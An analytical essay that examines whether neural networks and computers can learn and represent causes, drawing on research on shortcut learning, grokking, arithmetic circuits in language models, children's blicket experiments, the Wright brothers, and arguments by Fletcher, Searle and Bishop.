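*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects failures caused by shortcuts, which are features that predict well in the training data for an accidental reason and fail elsewhere. In its toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing.

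The training pictures did not show that shape was the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken this particular shortcut. As with Xia and colleagues' causal diagrams, an assumption built into the network's structure resolved an ambiguity in the data.

In a more worrying medical case from the same article, a network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scans, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there. This is unsurprising given how training works. Using the token reduces the error, so the weights that detect it grow. Once the error is small, the slopes are small too, so further training does little to make the network learn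 from the lungs.

Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by the smell of its paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was odd given their poor colour vision.

Newer and far larger models have the same weakness as those networks from 2020. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that language models link sentence patterns to topics. A model answered "France" when asked the nonsensical question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?" The researchers also further trained three sizes of the model OLMo 2 on facts from Wikipedia, using a separate sentence pattern for each kind of fact. The largest then completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, and 93% when key words had been swapped for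 their opposites. With a pattern from another topic, it completed only 40% correctly, and making the model larger didn't help.

The researchers planted this correlation on purpose, so we can't infer much about ordinary use from the size of the drop, although they also found signs of the effect in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The largest model usually needed more than the grammatical pattern to give the answer, since its score fell to 13% in the same experiment when the researchers put random words in the right grammatical slots.

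Tests of image understanding have a similar problem. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models the questions from six such tests but left out the images. The models described images that weren't there and kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. Some of that accuracy is luck, because the figure includes what random guessing would earn. The researchers also trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray test. On new questions from that test, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The results show that a model can score well on these tests by using hidden patterns in the wording, but not that models ignore an image when they have one.

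A neural network can learn accidental correlations even when it acts and sees the results. *Spurious Tool Use (2026)* describes agents trained by reinforcement learning that learned accidental links between cues in a task and the use of a tool, and so used the tool for the wrong reason. As a remedy, the paper proposes a reward that depends on whether the tool was necessary.

One defence against shortcuts is to train on more varied data, which can break accidental links. Another essay in The Transmitter describes causal mechanisms as the predictive relations that remain once spurious correlations are gone, but warns that persistence alone isn't enough to identify a mechanism. If every branch of the toothpaste shop has the same mix of customers, the link between toothpaste and brushes will persist in all of them without being causal.

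### A network that stopped memorising

A network that has memorised its training examples can later move beyond memorisation, which would not happen if training could only accumulate patterns. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, so that 8 + 6 gives 2 on a 12-hour clock. The researchers used a clock with 113 hours, trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and tested it on the rest.

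The network soon got all the training sums right by memorising the answers, but it got nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network was doing by then. It turned each number into an angle and added the angles. On the 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 6 is 180. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network did this with sines and cosines, using the school formula

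cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the matching one for the sine. It then gave each possible answer c a score of the form cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. At any one speed of rotation ω, some wrong answers score almost as well. The network therefore used five speeds and added up the scores, and only the right answer does well on all five.

The researchers tested this interpretation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five speeds raised the error sharply. The error fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five, so the rest had been slightly harmful.

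They also followed the change during training. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric method developed alongside the memorised answers, with no visible effect on the test results. The memorised part faded only in the last stage, up to pass 14,000, when the network got the unseen sums right.

The network was already answering the training sums correctly when the method began to form, so failed predictions alone can't explain the change. Nanda and colleagues trace it to weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step unless the error pushes it back up. The trigonometric method takes less total weight than a memorised table, so weight decay shifted the network from the table to the method. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks only memorised the training sums. With enough training examples,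 the method formed without a delay.

This is a clear counterexample to premise 2 as a general claim about training. The decisive stage removed patterns and left a compact rule that covers every case. The Transmitter's essay credits Newton with the same kind of gain. The rule is built from circles, as Ptolemy's astronomy was, but here the circles are correct because the problem itself is cyclic.

Learning modular addition does not show that a network can discover causes. Modular addition has no confounders, and the shortest rule that fits the training sums also gives the right answers to the others. In a causal problem, the shortest rule that fits the data may be false. The direct-cause model of the toothpaste sales is simpler than the shared-motive model, because it leaves out motives, and it fits the receipts equally well. Training that favours short rules could therefore lead a network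 to the wrong model.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition (2026)* explains how the method arises in two-layer networks by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training amplifies the random starting weights that happen to be better placed than others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)* notes earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a quite different mechanism for the same task.

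### How language models add

A language model has to learn far more than one kind of sum, and the way it does arithmetic can look much more like premise 2. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules.

Their main example is 226 − 68. One unit becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other units respond to other features of the problem, such as an even first number. Each has a small effect on the scores, and together they give 158 the highest score. The researchers matched 91% of the most important units to rules like these. When they switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average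 of 29 percentage points.

Llama 3 8B's errors are also what we would expect from a bag of rules. On problems the model got wrong, more of these units applied, on average, than on problems it got right, but their combined effect favoured the right answer slightly less. In Pythia 6.9B, a model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training, the rules built up gradually, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. This is the evidence from inside trained networks that most favours premise 2.

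Two later studies found more orderly methods. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) examined three models and found that they place numbers on a spiral and combine the spirals of the two inputs into one for the sum, much as the small network added angles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to Nikankin and colleagues' main model, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

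To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It doesn't go halfway round a circle of twelve months, as one might expect. It does the sum on several circles at once, each of which records the remainder after division by a different number. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company where many of the researchers work, gives the example of 6 + 8, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. Together with the remainders on the larger circles, these identify the answer as 14.

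Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units in one layer, which the model uses for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units of that type in the layer left it at 86%. The researchers also copied the internal activity from the August question into an unrelated addition problem. In such tests with months, the model gave the expected sum, such as 14, more than 60% of the time (counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never gave a month.

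Goodfire offers a plausible reason for the sharing. A model has a limited number of weights, so training favours reusing the same ones for related tasks. Premise 2 doesn't account for this pressure to reuse weights, because it assumes a formula that can always be patched again.

The two accounts of arithmetic conflict less than they seem. A unit that responds whenever a sum leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 looks like a narrow rule on its own, but together with units for the other remainders, it is part of a method that works for any sum in its range. Researchers still disagree about which description is better. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant? (2026)* builds on the heuristics account. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding (2026)* calls the shared circuit in Llama a truly general algorithm, though it also stresses that what looks like one mechanism is usually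 several working together.

The evidence for the shared circuit has gaps. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one model, and they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to change the model's answers by moving its position on them. The model also answered only 82% of the month questions correctly when the gap was a year or less, and most of its mistakes came when the answer ran past December. In many of the wrong answers, it got the sum right but failed to turn a number like 30 back into a month. Nobody has yet worked out how it does that step, so the model may be combining a general method for adding with a much less reliable way of converting the sum to a month.

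## How people guess at causes and test them by acting

The toothpaste shopkeeper can hold a giveaway, which a network trained on the shop's receipts can't do. Premise 4 is that people learn about causes this way, by inventing a possible cause and then acting to see whether it works, even with little data. Experiments provide good evidence that people learn about causes by acting. The evidence that they invent new possible causes, which matters more to Fletcher, comes mostly from famous examples.

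### Causal speculation and its neighbours

Fletcher and Benveniste (2025), in *Narrative Creativity*, explain this kind of thinking by contrasting what could be with what could happen. A customer could be someone who wants clean teeth, which is a possible state of affairs, and a statistician can put a probability on it. Free toothpaste could get people into the habit of brushing, which is a possible effect of a possible action. Fletcher and Benveniste deny that speculation about what could happen is a matter of probability. But Pearl's P(b | do(t)) is the probability of a result given an action, and with a causal model we can calculate it even for actions that nobody has taken. The notation doesn't specify where the model comes from, and causal speculation makes most sense as the step that supplies it.

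The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the name abduction to the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Suppose a shop sells out of toothbrushes one Tuesday. If a nearby dentist had told all her patients to buy new ones, the sellout would be unsurprising, so we have some reason to suspect that she did. Peirce's abduction is broader than the abduction in Pearl's method for counterfactuals, which only updates an existing model. People can also speculate about causes by starting with a goal and looking for an untried action that might achieve it.

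Felin and Holweg quote Peirce's view that the mind has "a natural adaptation to imagining correct theories of some kinds". He thought people could never have acquired any knowledge without this adaptation. A mind adapted in this way starts out leaning toward guesses that suit the world it lives in.

Karl Popper held that a scientist starts with a bold conjecture and then looks for tests that could eliminate it. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, contrasts this with the older view of Francis Bacon, who wanted scientists to collect observations first and derive general laws from them. Habaraduwa groups neural networks with Bacon's approach and argues that they predict without explaining. But Popper thought the origin of a conjecture had no bearing on its scientific merit, so a program that produced wild guesses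 and tested them severely would meet his standard.

Fletcher and Benveniste come close to accepting this for chess. They say that chess programs improve by playing each other because a checkmate shows which moves worked. They argue that language models can't teach themselves this way because a computer can't recognise a successful piece of writing. If they are right, language models are short of tests, which is a different problem from being unable to guess.

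The philosopher James Woodward's theory defines what a cause is, regardless of how someone came to think of it. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The Moon causes the tides, although nobody can move it, because the tides would change if it were somewhere else. Bonawitz (2010) quotes Woodward's point that the same causal relation exists when other people intervene and "in nature even when no other agents are involved". A child who has this idea of a cause can press a switch, see a light come on, and expect the light to come on if a falling book hits the switch. Under Woodward's definition, a guess about causes is a guess about what an intervention would change, so people can test it by acting.

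### The case against flight

Felin and Holweg argue that around 1900 anyone who followed the evidence would have concluded that people would never fly in a machine heavier than air.

In 1888 the American scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly. Ostriches and emus stay on the ground, and even turkeys and bustards have trouble taking off. He inferred that flying animals have a weight limit and that human flight was therefore impossible. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb added that insects are the most numerous fliers and that the largest flier, the condor, weighs much less than a man. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of the time, said he had not "the slightest molecule of faith in aerial navigation".

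Past attempts to fly were also discouraging. The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. In the autumn of 1903, a public test of an airplane built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, failed. The New York Times estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years, but Wilbur and Orville Wright flew that December.

On a common view of rationality, people should hold each belief as strongly as the evidence supports it, which Felin and Holweg call data-belief symmetry. A mismatch, such as a belief that goes beyond the data or against them, is a data-belief asymmetry. Psychologists mostly treat these mismatches as faults, such as confirmation bias and wishful thinking. Felin and Holweg argue that new knowledge also depends on them, because a belief can lead someone to look for data that don't exist yet. Wilbur Wright wrote that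 he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible" and expected to lose money over it, if not his life.

This belief led the brothers to ask why earlier machines had failed. They got records of past attempts from the Smithsonian and split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. To understand steering, they watched how birds position their wings when they bank and turn. They thought that twisting an aircraft's wings would make one side meet the air at a steeper angle than the other, causing the aircraft to roll. According to *The Wright Brothers Versus the Wrong Brothers*, their first model was a box for a bicycle inner tube, and they immediately built a kite to test the idea. Their idea is a good example of causal speculation because it specifies a cause and an effect, and suggests a way to produce the cause and watch for the effect.

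The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel to study lift and measured the forces on model wings of different shapes, at different angles. Lilienthal had tested only one shape, and the brothers found that some of his figures overstated the lift. Their own measurements were critical to the design of the aircraft. They asked the US Weather Bureau where to fly it and chose Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, which had steady wind, open space, soft sand and privacy.

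### What the Wrights' success shows

LeConte's data showed that the heaviest birds don't fly. They didn't support his conclusion that a heavy machine couldn't fly, because building a machine is an intervention, and a machine can have an engine, which no bird has. He mistook a correlation in passive data for a causal limit. So the case is good evidence for premise 3, and it shows a distinguished scientist making the mistake that critics expect of neural networks.

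Some of the evidence also favored flight. Birds fly despite being heavier than air, Lilienthal had made many successful glides before the one that killed him, and in 1896 one of Langley's unpiloted steam-powered models flew more than half a mile. Felin and Holweg write that the Wrights ignored the naysayers' data, but they also describe how carefully the brothers studied everyone else's data.

Felin and Holweg follow the philosopher Frank Ramsey in measuring a belief by a person's willingness to act on it. But Ramsey measured belief by the odds at which someone would bet, and an unlikely bet can be worth making if the payoff is large enough. Suppose the evidence gave the Wrights only a 5% chance of success, the experiments would cost $1,000, and success would be worth $100,000. The expected return would be $5,000, five times the cost, so a person whose belief matched the evidence exactly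 would have had good reason to build the same kite and wind tunnel.

Many people who failed were as confident as the Wrights. Langley believed in powered flight, and Lilienthal risked his life to fly. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines have defied the evidence for centuries, and none has succeeded. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked their example "opportunistically", and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a belief is a delusion or ahead of its time. In an article for managers, Felin concedes that it is easy to look back at successful companies and credit their success to their theories. The Wrights stand out more for how they tested their belief than for how strongly they held it. They tested one part at a time, mostly without risking a full-sized aircraft.

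The case shows that a good hypothesis directs the collection of data. LeConte looked at the weight of birds, while the Wrights looked at how birds' wings moved in a turn. As Felin and Holweg put it, quoting the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, "things are not labeled evidence in nature". The case also shows that an idea can be worth testing when most experts reject it, but it doesn't show that a machine could not have had the idea.

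Felin and Holweg argue from a thought experiment about a language model trained on the writings of Galileo's time. They expect that it would have been much more likely to endorse astrology than to agree with Galileo that the Earth goes round the Sun. But the same was true of most people who had read those writings. The thought experiment compares an ordinary language model with one of the most original scientists in history.

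Better evidence might come from business, where Felin and others want firms to develop and test their own theories. *Theory-Based Decisions* describes tools and processes that help managers do this. A trial of such tools can show whether managers do better with them, but not whether managers reason in a way that computers can't. Managers' need for these tools suggests that people don't automatically form good theories.

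### Experiments on causal learning

Psychologists have studied more ordinary causal learning in controlled experiments, often with the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. An experimenter actually controls the box in secret. In 2001 the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues told three- and four-year-olds that blickets make the machine go. The children then watched two kinds of demonstration and said which blocks were blickets.

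| | One-cause task | Two-cause task |
|---|---|---|
| Block A alone | Worked 1 time out of 1 | Worked 3 times out of 3 |
| Block B alone | Worked 0 times out of 1 | Worked 2 times out of 3 |
| A and B together | Worked 2 times out of 2 | Not shown |
| Children who called A a blicket | 96% | 97% |
| Children who called B a blicket | 41% | 81.5% |

In both tasks, the music played every time A was on the box and two of the three times B was. A child who only counted how often each block went with music would judge B the same way in both tasks. But in the one-cause task, B worked only when A was there too, so A is enough to explain the music. The children were half as likely to call B a blicket in that task, although 41% still did.

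*Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability* reports that most children can make this kind of inference, called screening off, by the age of 19 months. By 24 months, most can also infer indirectly that B is a blicket when A and B start the machine together but A alone does not. *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions* (Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour, 2007) extended the research from picking out causes to working out the structure of a causal system.

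The children needed very little data, as premise 4 says people do. Four placements of blocks are far too few to establish a correlation statistically, but the children seem to have assumed that the machine behaves consistently, and they already knew from the experimenter what kind of thing makes it go. Gopnik (2021), reviewing two decades of research, writes that even very young children learn causal models "from data in the ways that Pearl suggested". This is good support for premise 4, but it is awkward for Fletcher because Pearl's methods are algorithms.

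Adults can predict the result of an action that they have never seen anyone take. In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) gave participants a causal model of substances in animals' blood. In one version, substance P raised both H and X, and X raised S. The participants then studied records in which P was high in half of the animals and every link worked without fail, so H and S were always high together. If an animal's H was naturally high, its P must have been high too, so its S would certainly be high. But if someone had raised H with an injection, the high H would be no evidence about P, and the chance of high S would still be 50%.

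In another version, H also raised X by way of a fifth substance. An injection of H would then raise S every time. The correct answers for the chance that S is high were:

| | H does not influence X | H raises X |
|---|---|---|
| H is naturally high | 100% | 100% |
| Someone raises H | 50% | 100% |
| H is naturally normal | 0% | 0% |
| Someone keeps H normal | 50% | 50% |

Across four experiments in *Seeing Versus Doing*, participants gave different predictions for seeing and doing, and the predictions depended on the causal structure, as Pearl's theory predicts. Associations learned from the records can't explain this. Waldmann, Hagmayer and Blaisdell later argued in *Beyond the Information Given* (2006) that people who knew only correlations could not understand the difference between observing and intervening. But the participants in *Seeing Versus Doing* didn't have to discover the causal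 diagram, because the instructions supplied it.

Discovering a diagram is harder. In 2003 Mark Steyvers and his colleagues showed people the thoughts of imaginary aliens and asked them which aliens were reading whose minds. According to Waldmann and Hagmayer's summary, people learned something from watching and did somewhat better when they could intervene, but were still "far from ideal". David Lagnado and Steven Sloman found much the same in 2004 and attributed much of the advantage of intervening to timing. If someone changes one thing and another changes straight afterwards, the order is a strong clue to which is the cause.

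People who choose their own interventions also have to decide which ones are worth trying. *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* describes a blicket task in which participants can put any combination of blocks on the machine. They have to find out which blocks are blickets and what rule the machine follows, such as whether one blicket is enough to start it. Researchers have since given similar tasks to AI agents.

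In all these experiments, the experimenter provided the possible causes, which were blocks, substances or aliens. The results are therefore good evidence that people test causes and reason about them, but little evidence that people can think of new ones. The Wrights' twisting wing is still better evidence of that.

### Where people go wrong

People also make systematic mistakes about causes, many of which Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie reviewed in 2014. One mistake is using information that a causal model makes irrelevant. In the shared-motive model of the toothpaste sales, a customer who wants clean teeth has a 70% chance of buying a brush, whether or not she buys toothpaste. People who know such a model still tend to raise their estimate when they learn that she bought toothpaste.

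People also misjudge rival causes. Wet grass is a sign of rain, but less so if the sprinkler was on. When people hear about the sprinkler, they lower their estimate of the chance of rain, but usually by too little. Some of these errors may arise because people imagine causal links that aren't in the model they were taught, which is often sensible outside a laboratory.

People can misjudge causes even when they test them by acting. Helena Matute and her colleagues have studied what they call illusions of causality, often with a fictitious medicine that does nothing. If most patients get better anyway, participants tend to conclude that the medicine works, especially when they give it to nearly everyone. Suppose 80% of patients recover with or without it, and someone treats 90 out of 100. They will see 72 patients recover with treatment and only 8 without it. The recovery rates are identical,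 but the 72 successes are much easier to notice. Treating only half of the patients would make the comparison clearer, but someone who believes in the medicine is reluctant to withhold it.

A researcher whom Sandusky interviewed sees such errors as a side effect of a useful habit. Humans and many other species are tuned to look for causal patterns, so they sometimes find causes in coincidences.

People also overestimate how well they understand the causes they know about. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who knows that the handle makes the toilet flush knows a cause and can use it, but may not know what happens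 inside the cistern.

None of this refutes premise 4, since people who reason badly about causes are still reasoning about causes. But the same standard has to apply to machines, so mistakes about causes don't by themselves show that a language model has no causal model. A fair test would also give people the same questions.

### Learning causes from other people

Like Pearl, Felin and Holweg accept that people learn much of what they know from the testimony of others, and they think this is reasonable because nobody could check everything. Expert testimony about flight was wrong, but the Wrights relied on testimony too, starting with the Smithsonian's records and Lilienthal's figures. They found the errors in Lilienthal's figures only because they measured lift themselves.

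Participants in the experiments also learned about causes from testimony. Gopnik's children heard that blickets make the machine go, and Waldmann and Hagmayer's participants read which things raised which others. Waldmann and Hagmayer think that in real life, too, people usually come to the data with some idea of what could influence what, from instructions, the order of events, their own actions or what they already know, and then use the data mainly to estimate how strong each influence is.

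The evidence supports a modest version of premise 4. People distinguish causes from correlations, can predict the results of actions they have never seen, and learn more when they can act, though they make many mistakes. Some people occasionally think of a cause that nobody had proposed. Fletcher's stronger claim, that causal reasoning can work with "no data", is true only if "no data" means no data about the particular action. The Wrights had no records of an aircraft with twisting wings, but they could work from birds, a cardboard box and other people's failures. A computer could have that kind of information too, so premise 4 can't distinguish brains from computers unless something about the hardware prevents a computer from using that information to form a causal hypothesis.

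## The claim that logic gates cannot represent causes

Premise 5, that computers can never reason about causes, rests on Fletcher's account of how brains are wired. In the Nautilus essay, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Neurons pass signals in one direction, so connecting neuron A to neuron Z makes a one-way circuit, A → Z.
2. That circuit is the brain thinking "A causes Z".
3. A computer calculates in its arithmetic logic unit, a block of AND, OR and NOT gates, and everything it does there has the form of an equation, "A equals Z".
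4. An equation means the same thing backwards, as 2 + 2 = 4 means the same as 4 = 2 + 2.
5. So a computer can't think "A causes Z". The closest it can get is an if-then rule, which is only a correlation.

The first step is nearly right. Most connections between neurons are one-way, though some are electrical junctions that let current flow both ways. The later steps have much bigger problems.

### Gates and programs also run one way

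Signals in a logic gate go from its inputs to its output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, so the gate can't be run backwards to find out which. Similarly, the equation 2 + 2 = 4 can be written in either direction, but a circuit that adds 2 and 2 can't recover them from 4, because 1 and 3 also add up to 4.

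Programs are made of instructions, not reversible equations. The equation x = x + 1 can't be true, but in many programming languages the same line is an instruction to add 1 to the current value of x and store the result. Pearl's structural causal models also run one way because they use assignments.

Four gates are enough to represent a simple cause, including the difference between observing and intervening. Let rain be 1 when it rains and mud be 1 when the ground is muddy. Let s be 1 if someone takes control of the mud and 0 if nobody does, and let v be the state that person chooses. Then

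mud = (s AND v) OR ((NOT s) AND rain)

| Situation | s | v | Rain | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains and nobody interferes | 0 | either | 1 | 1 |
| It is dry and nobody interferes | 0 | either | 0 | 0 |
| It rains and someone scrapes the mud away | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It is dry and someone makes mud with a hose | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In this circuit, rain changes the mud unless someone has taken control of the mud, and changing the mud never changes the rain. Fletcher thinks gates can't capture this asymmetry. The circuit was designed by a person who already knew about rain and mud, so it isn't evidence that a computer can discover causes. But Fletcher argues that gates can't represent a cause at all, wherever the knowledge comes from.

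Ordinary computers also run much larger causal models. In 2018 Microsoft released DoWhy, a Python library that implements Pearl's causal calculus, as the computer scientist Mark Bishop notes in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021). Three years after DoWhy's release, Fletcher published the essay denying that a computer can ever run the calculus. Users of such software normally supply the causal diagram, but the diagram is an input to the calculus, not a step in it.

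### The direction of a signal and what it represents

In reply to the point about one-way gates, Fletcher agrees that a computer "exists in four dimensions", in that its parts work in time, by cause and effect. But he says it "can only think in three", because those parts can only run logic, which is timeless.

Fletcher reasonably distinguishes how a device works from what it represents, but he doesn't apply this distinction to neurons. He infers that the brain is thinking "A causes Z" from the fact that a signal travels from A to Z. If signals travelling in one direction through a chip don't amount to a thought about causes, he needs some further reason to say that they do in a brain.

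People often reason from effects to causes. A doctor works out a disease from its symptoms, and someone who sees mud on a path may think of rain. Brain activity related to mud has then led to activity related to rain, but the person doesn't believe that mud causes rain. So the brain can't identify the cause from the direction in which signals travel.

Bill Benzon, who wrote *Can computers do narrative?*, made a related objection to Fletcher's longer article in the journal *Narrative*. Night always follows day without being caused by it, so a brain that recorded only their order would not have recorded a cause. Benzon takes this point from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that we only observe one kind of event regularly following another, never a cause producing its effect.

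Benzon also doubts that brains store a chain of events as a chain of cells. The nursery rhyme "The House That Jack Built" leads from a farmer sowing corn, through a cock, a priest and a cow, to the malt in Jack's house. Fletcher gives no evidence that a brain remembers this sequence with one neuron per event, connected in order. Benzon thinks that even a simple object involves a population of neurons. He adds that the meaning of a signal in a computer depends on the software, and that the same gates can simulate light, model protein folding or process text.

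Benzon doubts that computers will ever handle stories as fluently as people do, but he doesn't think logic gates are the reason.

### Acting without input

Fletcher described a second difference in his interview with Ohio State Alumni Magazine. He said that a transistor processes information, while a neuron "can function without inputs" by initiating actions. He therefore sees little danger of AI taking over the world: "If you don't want AI to do something, just don't prompt it."

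Some neurons fire without any input, but some circuits also produce signals without any input. If an engineer connects three NOT gates in a ring, no combination of 0s and 1s satisfies all three, so the signal keeps flipping while the power is on. Ordinary computers also have a clock that ticks without an input signal, and a program can use it to start an action at any time.

Starting an action doesn't require any idea of its effects, either. The heart's pacemaker cells start each beat by themselves without reasoning about causes. Fletcher also says in the interview that AI can't make plans, because plans are stories and AI can't think in stories. But researchers have found planning inside language models.

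Fletcher is probably right that quantum computers wouldn't help. An ordinary computer can in principle calculate anything that a quantum computer can, although it may take far longer. World models are different because they change what the computer represents. The rain circuit is a tiny world model, and it represents a cause using the same gates that Fletcher thinks cannot represent one.

### A machine, but not a logic machine

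Fletcher's general reply to critics is that brains are a different kind of machine. In the Nautilus essay, he says that a neuron "has functions that cannot be reduced to logic gates", though he accepts that some future technology might share them. In the Ohio State interview, he compares AI to a wheel, which rolls forward faster than a leg can walk but can't kick or climb stairs. He thinks AI similarly improves one function of the neuron but loses the rest.

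A computer is much less specialised than a wheel, because it can simulate other machines. Simulating a calculation produces its actual result, even though a simulated leg can't kick a real ball. If a neuron is a machine that follows the known laws of physics, a large enough computer should be able to reproduce its behaviour, and a simulated brain should reach the same conclusion about free toothpaste as the original. To reject this argument, Fletcher would have to identify something that neurons do and no computer can simulate.

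Neurons can respond in degrees, while transistors in a processor are either on or off, and this once seemed to be a fatal limit on AI. Fletcher himself calls the difference "basically irrelevant", because methods such as Bayesian statistics let computers imitate graded responses. He never explains why software can't imitate one-way connections too. Artificial neural networks already have them, since the inputs to each unit determine its output and not the reverse.

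### Bishop's claim that computers understand nothing

Bishop goes further than Fletcher. He thinks AI makes mistakes because computation can't produce understanding of any kind, of causes or anything else, and he gives three arguments.

The first is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines sitting in a room with a rule book for choosing which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. The rules are so good that his answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't.

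For the second, Bishop turns to the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas, who start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules covering basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their minds can't be following such rules. But they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and they may have no way of knowing that about the rules their own brains follow. Bishop acknowledges that the argument has many critics.

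The third argument is Bishop's own. If running a program could make a computer conscious, he says, then a rock could be conscious too. A rock passes through a long series of physical states, and someone could make a table matching each one to a state of the program during a particular run. Critics object that the rock isn't running the program, because it wouldn't have gone through the right states if the program's input had been different.

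None of these arguments depends on causation. Searle's would work just as well for questions about chess or spelling, and he assumes that the answers are good. In Bishop's view, a computer that correctly answered every question about toothpaste, including what Ann would have done, would still understand nothing. He also calls work on causal cognition a "huge advance" in the mathematics of causation and expects it to help with particular tasks.

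Bishop also predicts that machines without understanding won't be able to transfer knowledge smoothly from one field to another. Researchers can test that prediction, but it doesn't follow from the Chinese room thought experiment, because the room's answers are as good as a person's.

### How brains learn that one thing leads to another

If brains recorded causes directly, we might expect to find this in how the connections between neurons change. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire. The simplest mathematical version is

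Δw = η × a × z

Here Δw is the change in the connection's strength, a and z are the activity of the two cells, and η is a small learning rate. Swapping a and z doesn't change Δw, so this rule responds only to the cells being active together, which is a correlation.

Later experiments showed that the order of firing often matters as well. At many synapses, the connection from A to Z becomes stronger if A fires up to a few hundredths of a second before Z, and weaker if A fires just after. This effect, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, is the closest thing in the brain to Fletcher's arrow.

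But one event can come before another without causing it. Suppose Bob always thinks of toothpaste just before a toothbrush, and the cells for the two fire in that order. The timing rule will strengthen the connection from toothpaste to toothbrush, even though Bob buys both because he wants clean teeth. His brain will then contain the same if-then rule that Fletcher dismisses as mere correlation in a computer.

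The standard theory of dopamine, a chemical that affects learning throughout the brain, is that it signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, much like the error used to train a neural network. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a more sophisticated role, in which dopamine helps animals look back from a reward and learn which events came before it more often than chance would explain.

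Jeong and colleagues tested the two theories by measuring dopamine in mice. In one test, mice received sugar water at unpredictable times, and their dopamine response grew with experience, as the new theory predicted and the standard one did not. Other neuroscientists have since argued that prediction errors can explain such results, given a better account of how animals keep track of their situation.

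Even if Jeong and colleagues are right, the "causal associations" in their title are weaker than causes in Pearl's sense. In a typical experiment of this kind, a tone sounds and then an animal gets sugar water. The laboratory equipment produces both, so the tone doesn't cause the sugar water. An animal that only looked back at what came before the reward would still treat the tone as the cause.

In *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning* (2023), Benjamin Lansdell and Konrad Kording showed how a neuron could estimate its own causal effect. A neuron that tends to fire before a reward may not have helped cause it, since any of the many other neurons active at the same time (the confounders) could be responsible.

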